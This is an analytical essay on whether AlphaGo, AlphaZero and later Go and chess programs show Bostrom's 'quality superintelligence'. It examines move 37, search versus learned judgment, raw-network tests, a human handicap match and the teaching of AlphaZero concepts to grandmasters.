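# Whether AlphaGo and other superhuman game-playing AIs are evidence of quality superintelligence

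## What quality superintelligence means and how AlphaGo chooses a move

Quality superintelligence is one of three kinds of superhuman mind that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such a mind is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. People debating whether such a mind is possible often discuss programs that play board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one at Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A successor, AlphaZero (2017), learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from little more than the rules and reached superhuman strength. Some players and researchers saw these games as a first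 sign of thinking qualitatively better than ours, while critics thought the machine was just looking at more positions.

Judging between them requires knowing what Bostrom's term demands, and what AlphaGo computes before it plays a move.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. He concedes that this definition is vague, so he divides superintelligence into different forms.

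A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a digital emulation of a brain that runs at ten thousand times biological speed and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance across very general domains far exceeds that of any present mind or group. Firms and academic communities are familiar but weaker forms of collective intelligence.

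*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes quality superintelligence as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. It repeats Bostrom's analogies to the gap between other animals and humans, and to the gap between people with and without a particular cognitive capability. It adds its own analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The guide also notes that ten times the speed is a clear idea, but it is not obvious what ten times the quality would be.

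A rough test for telling speed from quality is whether extra time would make up the difference. A person given ten thousand times as long to think could match a speed superintelligence on any single problem, but a chimpanzee given that much extra time would still not prove a theorem. Bostrom holds that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" and differ only in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at as it stands. Only direct reach matters for AlphaGo, since a Go program cannot build a better mind.

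### Instance and evidence

AlphaGo is not a quality superintelligence, and nothing we discover about its play could make it one, because the definition requires breadth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence exceed humans in "virtually all domains of interest", and note that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, explains that the definition needs to cover many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Bostrom himself groups chess programs with calculators and with bats, which interpret sonar better than people do.

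The word "superintelligence" fits badly even within a single game. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. The draw is obvious to a human, but Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out.

The definition does not settle whether AlphaGo is evidence that minds can differ from ours in quality. People have studied Go for thousands of years, and every game has an indisputable result. Go would provide some evidence of a difference in quality if machines found good ideas that all those generations had missed and would not have found with more time at the board, but not if machines overtook human players through speed alone.

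In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name three possible sources of superhuman ability: the pure computational power of machines, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They call the last two "super-human knowledge". They represent what humans know and what the machine knows as two overlapping sets, H and M, and are interested in the part of M that lies outside H.

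Computing power corresponds closely to Bostrom's speed form. Evidence for the quality form would have to come from the part of M outside H, but not everything there would count. For example, a player who has memorised more openings than anyone else knows things that others do not, but nobody would call that a different quality of mind.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses two neural networks to reduce the search. One narrows the choice of moves, and the other removes the need to follow each line to the end of the game.

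The first is the policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. The team trained it to predict the moves that strong human players had made in nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet server. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A move's prior is the probability that this network gives it before AlphaGo looks ahead.

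A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team then used it to generate about 30 million games of self-play, which they used to train a second network, the value network, to estimate who will win from a given position. They took only one position from each game because, when they had trained on every position from complete human games, the network had memorised the outcomes and judged new positions poorly.

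During a match, a tree search puts the networks to work. The search consists of a great many simulations, each of which goes through the same steps:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the simulation moves down the tree of possible continuations, picking a move at each point by a fixed rule.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, it evaluates the position there. AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, a very fast and rather crude game played to the end.
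3. It carries this evaluation back up the path. Every move along the way gains one visit, and its average value, Q, shifts accordingly.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a visit count is less sensitive to outliers than the move's average value, Q. If that move does not also have the highest Q, the match version searches for longer.

The rule in step 1 sends the simulation to the move with the highest score, where

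score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.10 means a winning chance of about 55%. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is large for a move with a high prior P, shrinks as the search visits that move, and grows slowly as the search visits other moves. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Silver and colleagues set it to 5 in the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

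The priors in this formula come from the network trained on human games, not from the stronger copy trained by self-play. The team found that AlphaGo played better with the human-trained priors, presumably because humans consider a more diverse set of promising moves. A very low prior therefore means that, by the network's estimate, a strong human would almost never play there.

In an example with invented numbers, the rare move has a prior of 0.0001, no visits and a Q of 0. Its rival has a prior of 0.3, a Q of 0.10 and half of all visits so far.

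| Simulations so far | Score of the rare move | Score of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 5,001 ≈ 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1 ≈ 0.16 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.3 × 316 / 50,001 ≈ 0.11 |

After 10,000 simulations, the search still hasn't tried the rare move. The two moves' scores cross at about 51,000 simulations, and by 100,000 the rare move scores clearly higher, so the search would select it. Playouts ran at roughly 1,000 a second on each processor thread, so a machine with 40 threads could reach 100,000 in a few seconds. The example leaves out a rescaling that the real program applies to the network's probabilities.

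Once the search has tried the rare move, AlphaGo's learned evaluation determines whether it explores the move further. If the first visit, at 100,000 simulations, returns a value of 0.30, the bonus halves to 0.08, but the score is now 0.38. That is well above the rival's score, so the search begins to visit the rare move more often. The move still needs more than 50,000 visits before AlphaGo will play it. If the first visit instead returns −0.20, the score drops to −0.12, and with the rival's value unchanged, the search will not try the move again until about 1.5 million simulations have gone by.

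The division of labour is less clean in practice, because Q averages everything found below a move, so a strong reply found ten moves deep also affects it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post on the move from the second game against Lee, argues that the prior and the playouts both derived from human games, so the high value that led AlphaGo to choose the move despite its low prior must have come from the value network, and hence from self-play. That is plausible, but a line of play found by the search could also have contributed. The post also notes that the published description doesn't guarantee that AlphaGo evaluates every legal move at least once. This is correct for a search of limited length, although an unvisited move's bonus keeps growing as long as the search runs.

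AlphaGo's search is far more selective than brute force. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov.

### Learning without human games

Unlike the versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee, which first trained on human games, AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. Google DeepMind (2017) presented it in October of that year. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that outputs move probabilities and a value, and a search that uses no playouts. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for every move. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to the share of visits the search gave each move, and its value is closer to the game's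 actual result. The improved network makes the search stronger in the next round of games, which gives the network better targets to train on.

A loop like this could easily keep reinforcing the moves that already have high priors. With the constant from the example above, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would get a bonus of only 0.02 after 1,600 simulations, and the search would never try it. The designers therefore mix random noise into the priors at the start of every self-play search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search may try any move. AlphaZero, which *Truth from Zero* (2017) describes as a generalization of AlphaGo Zero, applies the same method to chess and shogi.

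After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48, so greater computing power during play can't explain the result. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better but played worse, which led them to suggest that AlphaGo Zero may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The finding supports the claim that the strategy is different, but it doesn't show that humans couldn't learn it, since a new style isn't necessarily hard to adopt.

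Speed also matters during training. A longer run of AlphaGo Zero included 29 million games of self-play, which would take a person playing one game a day about 80,000 years. Someone who thinks AlphaGo's advantage is speed can accept that the network contains knowledge no human has, but argue that any good mind would have acquired it with that much practice.

### What playing strength measures

Playing strength is usually given as an Elo rating, a scale on which only the differences between ratings matter. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 75%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Silver and colleagues rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3,144, the one that beat Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. *Truth from Zero* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. At a gap of 1,500 points, the Elo formula predicts that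 the human would win about one game in 5,600, but this is an extrapolation, since AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs.

An Elo gap measures how often one player beats another but doesn't show why. In the 2016 tournament, the same AlphaGo program was rated 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 on many machines, a gain of 250 points from hardware alone. A high rating could therefore come from any of the three sources that Schut and colleagues list.

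### What each view predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions when the conditions of play change. If AlphaGo's advantage comes only from search and speed, it should disappear when the program plays without search, choosing whichever move its network rates highest. It should also disappear, or at least shrink considerably, when the human gets much more time. If the advantage comes from knowledge, some of it should remain after both changes.

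Both tests are imperfect. Human players also look ahead, so a match between a network without search and a person who is free to calculate favours the person. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the results of search, so strong play without search would still depend heavily on earlier computation.

Knowledge may also be teachable, unlike raw calculating speed, and Schut and colleagues tested this with four chess grandmasters. Success in such an experiment would indicate that the machine's advantage included something besides calculation. It would also indicate that humans can learn it, whereas no one expects a chimpanzee to learn a theorem.

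## What players and developers said about move 37 and AlphaZero's chess

Most claims that AlphaGo thinks differently from people go back to move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing black, made a shoulder hit on the fifth line, counting from the nearest edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, but AlphaGo used it against one on the fourth. Conventional teaching advised against this because the opponent can extend along the fourth line, and players thought this gave away too much territory in return for influence over the centre.

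### Reactions in Seoul

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was giving the English commentary. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently because he assumed it couldn't belong there. The next day he told the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, called it "not a human move". In Coconote's transcript of the documentary *AlphaGo*, a professional recalls thinking it was a mistake, since people would never play there: "It's just bad. We don't know why." The last remark suggests that players had inherited the objection as a rule of thumb rather than working it out themselves.

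Lee was out smoking when AlphaGo played the move. He spent more than 12 minutes on his reply, instead of the usual minute or two. He says in the film that he had taken AlphaGo for a machine that calculates probabilities, and that this move convinced him it was creative. At the press conference he said he had never felt he was leading during the game. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) also quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

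Redmond's own account of the match was more measured. He found nothing original in AlphaGo's first game, which he called "just plainly strong". He admired the second game as a whole, but thought Lee had a good chance until the middle, when Lee played a few slack moves and AlphaGo quietly built a lead. By this account, move 37 was a surprise in an even game, and AlphaGo took the lead only later.

### The figure of 1 in 10,000

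After the game, one of AlphaGo's developers looked up how the program had rated move 37 before searching. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported that the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". This number is the move's prior, an estimate of how likely a person would be to play it, and AlphaGo's own search ranked the move first. People often repeat the number as if it meant that AlphaGo had thought the move almost worthless or had been very unlikely to choose it.

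Priors as low as 1 in 10,000 are common. If the network assigns 99% of its probability to ten moves in a position with 250 legal ones, the other 240 average about 1 in 24,000 each, and nearly all of them are bad. Move 37 was unusual because AlphaGo chose it despite its low prior. The prior also estimates how likely the internet players in the training data were to play the move, so it is weak evidence about what a world champion with two hours on the clock might consider.

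The programmers told Redmond that the move had been at the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of variations made it the first choice. Redmond said he didn't fully understand the mechanics, but he concluded that AlphaGo has good pattern-matching and "can also think itself out of that". In the film, the developer who looked up the figure similarly describes AlphaGo as having gone beyond its human guide. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, called the move creative in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), because it lay outside the way of playing that people had worked out over thousands of years. By that standard, any good move that people don't play is creative, however the program arrived at it.

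A Google Arts & Culture online exhibit about the film quotes the view that "no experienced human player would ever have played" move 37. The move's 1 in 10,000 probability can't establish that, because Google gave the same figure for a move that Lee played two games later.

### Move 37 under later analysis

Go programs have become much stronger since 2016. The main developer of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, ran a recent network on the position. Before any search, that network gives move 37 a prior probability of about 25%, 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's human-trained network. An earlier KataGo analysis, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), found that KataGo would have played one other move first and then, after White's answer, the same shoulder hit.

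Move 37 was good, but it does not seem to have won the game. According to KataGo's developer, the evaluation hardly changes over that move and the next two or three, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good. Hassabis (2026), however, calls the move "decisive" in *From games to biology and beyond* and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

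A good move can leave the evaluation unchanged. An evaluation assumes good play from both sides, so with a perfect evaluator a player's own move could never raise it, and would lower it only if the move was a mistake. The problem with Hassabis's version is that AlphaGo may have had other moves that were about as good, in which case it could have played one of them and kept the same chances. The stone did turn out to be useful, but a stone somewhere else might have been too. Redmond's account, in which Lee lost ground through slack moves in the middle game, fits the later analysis better.

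KataGo's developer, a fairly strong amateur, gives an analysis that counts against the view that AlphaGo was merely looking at more positions. No sharp tactics depend on move 37, he says, and the plausible continuations are easy to see. It is harder to judge whether the resulting arrangement of stones will be an asset over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he doubts that any person or program could settle this by calculation alone. He adds that modern programs are weakest at exact calculation. Professionals still occasionally out-calculate them in sharp fights, but he has never heard of a person beating them through better judgment in a slow accumulation of small advantages. If AlphaGo's successors owed their strength only to speed, one would expect them to be better at calculation than at judgment.

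He puts the programs' intuition on a continuum with that of top professionals, who also play moves that strong amateurs would never consider, and he doesn't conclude that the programs think in a different way. A defender of quality superintelligence could accept this, since Bostrom only requires a mind to be vastly better, which is compatible with a continuum. But the case then depends on how far along the continuum the programs are, and one move that gained little or nothing over the alternatives can't show that.

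The network of KataGo, a later program, learned from an enormous number of self-play games to recognise the fifth-line shoulder hit without search. This doesn't show that AlphaGo's network could do the same, and AlphaGo's priors suggest that it needed search to find the move. That search also involved chance. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* asks whether the same trained program would have played the move again, given the randomness in its playouts. If the alternatives were about as good, a second run could easily have ended in one of them.

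### Move 78 and AlphaGo's collapse

Lee won only the fourth game, and the move that turned it in his favour was as startling as move 37. He took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, and invaded it late. His 78th move was a wedge, which IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) describes as a white stone pushed in between two black ones. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that Redmond said on the day that the move "was really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win.

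By the following day Redmond had changed his mind about part of this. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that after a careful review he was convinced the move didn't actually work. AlphaGo could have refuted it but made a fatal mistake instead. Hassabis dated the mistake to move 79 in tweets reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*. The value network's output was around 70% at that point and only fell sharply at around move 87, so AlphaGo played on for about eight moves with a badly wrong estimate of the position. After that its moves became plainly bad. Commentators in the film can't make out what it is trying to do, and one developer remembers wondering whether it had become delusional.

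Silver cancelled the team's outing for the next day so they could look for a bug, but they found none. His colleague Ioannis Antonoglou told IT Brew that the only bug was Lee's ingenuity. According to DW, Lee thought he had found two weaknesses: AlphaGo had more trouble playing black, and it responded badly to an unexpected move.

The developers already knew about the second weakness. Silver had predicted a score of 4–1 before the match because, in about one test game in five, AlphaGo had developed what the team called a delusion, a gap in its understanding of a position that persisted for tens of moves. Silver later explained in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* that the team had collected 100 such positions and used them as a test. AlphaZero eventually judged all 100 correctly without any training aimed at them, and when the team restarted the training from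 scratch, it overcame the same delusions in roughly the same order.

That result traces the fault to the amount and method of AlphaGo's training. It also makes the 2016 program a poor candidate for quality superintelligence. The program judged most positions better than the best professionals did, but in a few it misjudged, for many moves in a row, a fight that a person had steered it into. A player who only did human thinking faster would not show this pattern, nor would one who understood everything people understand about Go and more.

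### AlphaZero's chess

In chess, the argument has been about AlphaZero's style rather than a single move. Silver described to MIT Technology Review a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and then offered a fifth. By chess players' rough count, a pawn is worth one point and a knight or bishop about three, so four pawns are worth more than a bishop, and a deficit of that size normally loses between strong players. Stockfish's evaluation gave Stockfish a huge advantage, but AlphaZero's evaluation favoured AlphaZero because its pieces were so well placed.

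Silver attributes the disagreement to how the two programs got their evaluations. People had written the rules Stockfish used at the time to score positions, so human opinion about what makes a position good limited its evaluations. AlphaZero had learned to score positions from its own games. More searching can't explain the difference, because Stockfish examined far more positions than AlphaZero did.

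This is better evidence than move 37 in one respect, because the two programs' evaluations differed sharply on who was winning, whereas later analysis finds that little depended on move 37. But the anecdote compares only two programs, so it doesn't show whether a grandmaster given the same position would have agreed with Stockfish or with AlphaZero. Silver calls AlphaZero's judgment "unthinkable according to the norms of chess", which seems too strong. Players have offered gambits, in which they give up a pawn or more for active pieces, for hundreds of years. AlphaZero gave up more than people usually dare, and for an advantage that took longer to arrive. Silver also told Communications of the ACM that AlphaZero has encouraged players to be more flexible and to rely less on counting material, which they could only do if its style made some sense to them.

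### The limits its makers set

Silver and Hassabis both praise the programs' creativity, but neither comes close to treating it as general. Silver's reservation is about flexibility. DeepMind got its results by dedicating a massive amount of computing power to one task, while a person can adapt to a change in a game's rules without "another 2,000 years" of practice.

Hassabis distinguishes AlphaGo's new strategy within Go from true invention, which he argues would mean inventing a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. This is too demanding as a test of whether AlphaGo's play surpassed Lee's in quality, since Lee did not invent a game either. But inventing such a game would take an ability that no result at the board could demonstrate. AlphaGo started from fixed rules and learned from millions of games that each ended in a clear win or loss. Nobody has a comparable way to score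 a proposed new game for depth, so whoever invents one also has to supply the standard for judging it.

### What the surprise of experts measures

Experts who are surprised by a move know that it is far from what people usually play, but not yet whether it is good. The commentators in Seoul were about as baffled by AlphaGo's bad moves after move 78 as they had been by move 37. During the fifth game, the developers still remembered the collapse two days earlier and were convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again. Redmond thought its 48th move looked like another mistake. AlphaGo predicted throughout the game that it would win, and it won.

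Surprise at a program's moves also wears off. By April 2017 the world champion Zhou Ruiyang had said, in a collection of comments published by Google DeepMind (2017), that since AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". A month later the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost to a newer version of the program. Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) quotes him as saying that the previous year's AlphaGo had been "pretty close to human beings" and that the new one played like "the God of Go". The earlier version had played the move that Fan Hui called "not a human move". Ke was comparing that version with a stronger successor, and professionals had had a year to study its games.

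People's surprise at a move also doesn't show what made the move surprising. A move may look strange because the program searched further than people can, because it judges positions better, or because it has blundered. The result of the game helps to rule out a blunder, but not reliably, since Lee's move 78 was unsound and he still won. It is harder to tell whether search or judgment explains a move, because AlphaGo used both for every move it played in Seoul.

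## Tests that separate learned judgment from search and speed

The simplest way to tell judgment from search is to test how well a program plays with its search reduced or switched off.

### AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero with less search

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while searching far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, about 875 times as many. Over 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The ratio was the same in shogi, where AlphaZero won 90 of 100 games against the program Elmo and lost 8.

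Counting positions understates AlphaZero's computation relative to Stockfish's, because passing one position through a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's hand-written scoring rules. AlphaZero got more out of each position, but it didn't necessarily use less computation overall. It also searched vastly more positions than a person does, since even a grandmaster considers at most a few per second.

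AlphaGo Zero allows a more direct test, because Silver and colleagues also entered its raw network in their tournament. The raw network plays the move it rates highest, with no tree search. It had a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. It was 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and 684 behind the one that beat Lee, which its rating implies it would beat in about 2% of games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has passed 3,900. If the scales are comparable, the network on its own was far weaker than the top professionals.

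AlphaGo Zero therefore lost its advantage over people when it played without search, as one would expect if the advantage came only from search and speed. But the 2,130-point gap between its ratings with and without search doesn't measure what search contributes by itself, because with a bad network the same search would mostly examine bad moves. The version that beat Lee also used search, and it lost every game to AlphaGo Zero. The 3,055 rating is also from 2017, and Go networks have improved since then, as KataGo's high prior for move 37 suggests.

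### Chess networks that play without search

Several groups have also tested how well networks play chess without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each move. In a game, the network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any replies.

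The model reached a rating of 2,895 against people at blitz chess, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved with search. Memorization can't explain these results, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

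Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups of opponents are hard to compare. The network also had help from Stockfish, but only in positions it was already winning. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, Stockfish chose among them, because the network couldn't distinguish a quick checkmate from a slow one and sometimes failed to make progress.

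The blog post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questioned the network's rating against humans, arguing that people who choose to challenge a bot are unusual opponents. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against people. The post's author then withdrew the objection.

Blitz has an advantage as a test of judgment because a raw network gains nothing from extra time, whereas a person uses it to calculate. With only seconds for each move, people also have to rely mostly on judgment, and under those conditions the network seems to be at least as good as many grandmasters. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that nobody has tested any of these networks at slower, classical time controls, and calls them "master" rather than "grandmaster" strength.

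Ruoss and colleagues also rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, with and without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) later tested a stronger network for Leela and tied its ratings to the same scale. A raw network can choose the move its policy rates highest, or evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move that leads to the best one. The second method is usually stronger, though strictly speaking it looks one move ahead.

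| Network | Raw, by policy | Raw, by value | With 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 2024 test | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2,299 | – |
| Chessformer | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

These ratings come from games between programs, so they can't be compared with human ratings. They do show that search still adds a lot, at least 440 points for both AlphaZero and Leela. But they also show better networks taking over work that search used to do. Chessformer's raw network, choosing by value, plays about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations a move. (AlphaZero searched far more than that in its match with Stockfish.)

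### Stored search and learned look-ahead

All of these networks learned from programs that searched. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish's evaluations, and Monroe and colleagues used games in which Leela had searched 600 positions for each move. One could object that a raw network is just reusing search that another program did in advance.

The network's skill did come largely from search. But the network has to apply what it learned to positions that no search examined, so it must have learned patterns that hold across positions. A grandmaster's intuition also comes partly from years of calculating variations, so it's hard to see why stored calculation should count as judgment in a person but not in a machine.

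Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a raw network, Chessformer, without further search. They had it play itself, choosing moves from the network alone, and trained it on the results for 2,000 steps. Their best version gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and they caution that picking the best of many versions inflates the figure. Nearly all of the network's strength still comes from imitating search, but the run was too short to show how far training without search could go.

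The researchers also trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. A puzzle usually has a forced solution that a player can calculate, so winning games evidently takes more than finding such solutions. However, the drop could also be a side effect of narrow training, which often damages a network's other skills.

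A second objection is that a network may look ahead internally, even without a tree search. Jenner and colleagues reported signs of this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Leela's network represents each of the 64 squares separately, so they replaced its internal activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position and measured how its choice of move changed. Squares involved in future moves were unusually important to that choice. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity also identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time in positions with a single best line. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found look-ahead of up to seven moves, though this depended heavily on the position.

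The network doesn't always play the best move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe this kind of failure as one in which the middle layers often find the winning move in a puzzle, and the last layer then replaces it with a safer one. The network's calculation also gets less reliable with depth. Chessformer's raw network solves 99.9% of checkmate-in-one puzzles but only 58% of checkmate-in-five puzzles.

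So a raw network does some calculating, and its results overstate how much judgment alone can do. But the amount of calculation is small, and it is fixed because every position passes through the same number of layers. Strong human players can also follow a line seven moves deep, so this look-ahead gives the network a far smaller advantage than AlphaZero had from examining 80,000 positions a second.

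The network's judgment may still rest on different ideas from ours. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a chess network with 270 million parameters. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". A simpler explanation is that the deeper layers have already turned the concepts into a choice of move and no longer need to keep them separate.

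### More time for the human

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. He started each game with two handicap stones. He reportedly had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. However, the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* refers to a "3-hour match". PC Gamer also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but others had already beaten the program by exploiting a systematic blind spot.

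Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, explains that the two-stone handicap and extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances. Since the organisers changed both at once, the result can't show how much each one helped. Two stones are a big advantage. One reviewer of the course reports an engine's estimate that they equal about 19 points, and professionals often win or lose by only a few. Testing the effect of time alone would require Shin to play KataGo without a handicap, using a long clock in some games and a short one in others.

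Three games is also a very small sample. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least two out of three half the time. The result is statistically compatible with a true winning chance of about 9% to 99%.

Shin's extra time was also modest. His five hours were only two and a half times the two hours Lee had in 2016, while the thought experiment that separates speed from quality gives the person ten thousand times as long. At about 75 moves each, Shin had four minutes a move, 12 times what KataGo had. KataGo also kept its search, so nobody has yet combined the two changes by matching a raw network against a top player with plenty of time to think.

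Go Magic says people need a handicap because they can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. If that is right, a few extra hours wouldn't close the gap. But few people can concentrate well for much longer than that at a time, so a fairer test of extra time might let the human think for days and keep notes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

One way to test whether a program has learned something people don't know is to try to teach it to them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of their 2023 paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) first had to extract ideas that AlphaZero had learned but not expressed in words.

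They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these probably involve something the program learned late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v, a direction in the network's internal activity, that ranked the chosen line at least as high at every step:

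v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line and a rejected one. If the plan was to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favour vectors with few non-zero entries and treat each resulting vector as a concept.

They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check whether a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct its vector from patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games and in AlphaZero's own. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

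The novelty check only covers what grandmasters have played. A concept they understood but rarely had a chance to use could pass as new. The researchers also represented the human games using AlphaZero's network, which may miss distinctions that matter to people.

Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

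| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough that several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised people. The grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's moves as "not natural", but could follow the reasoning once they had seen it.

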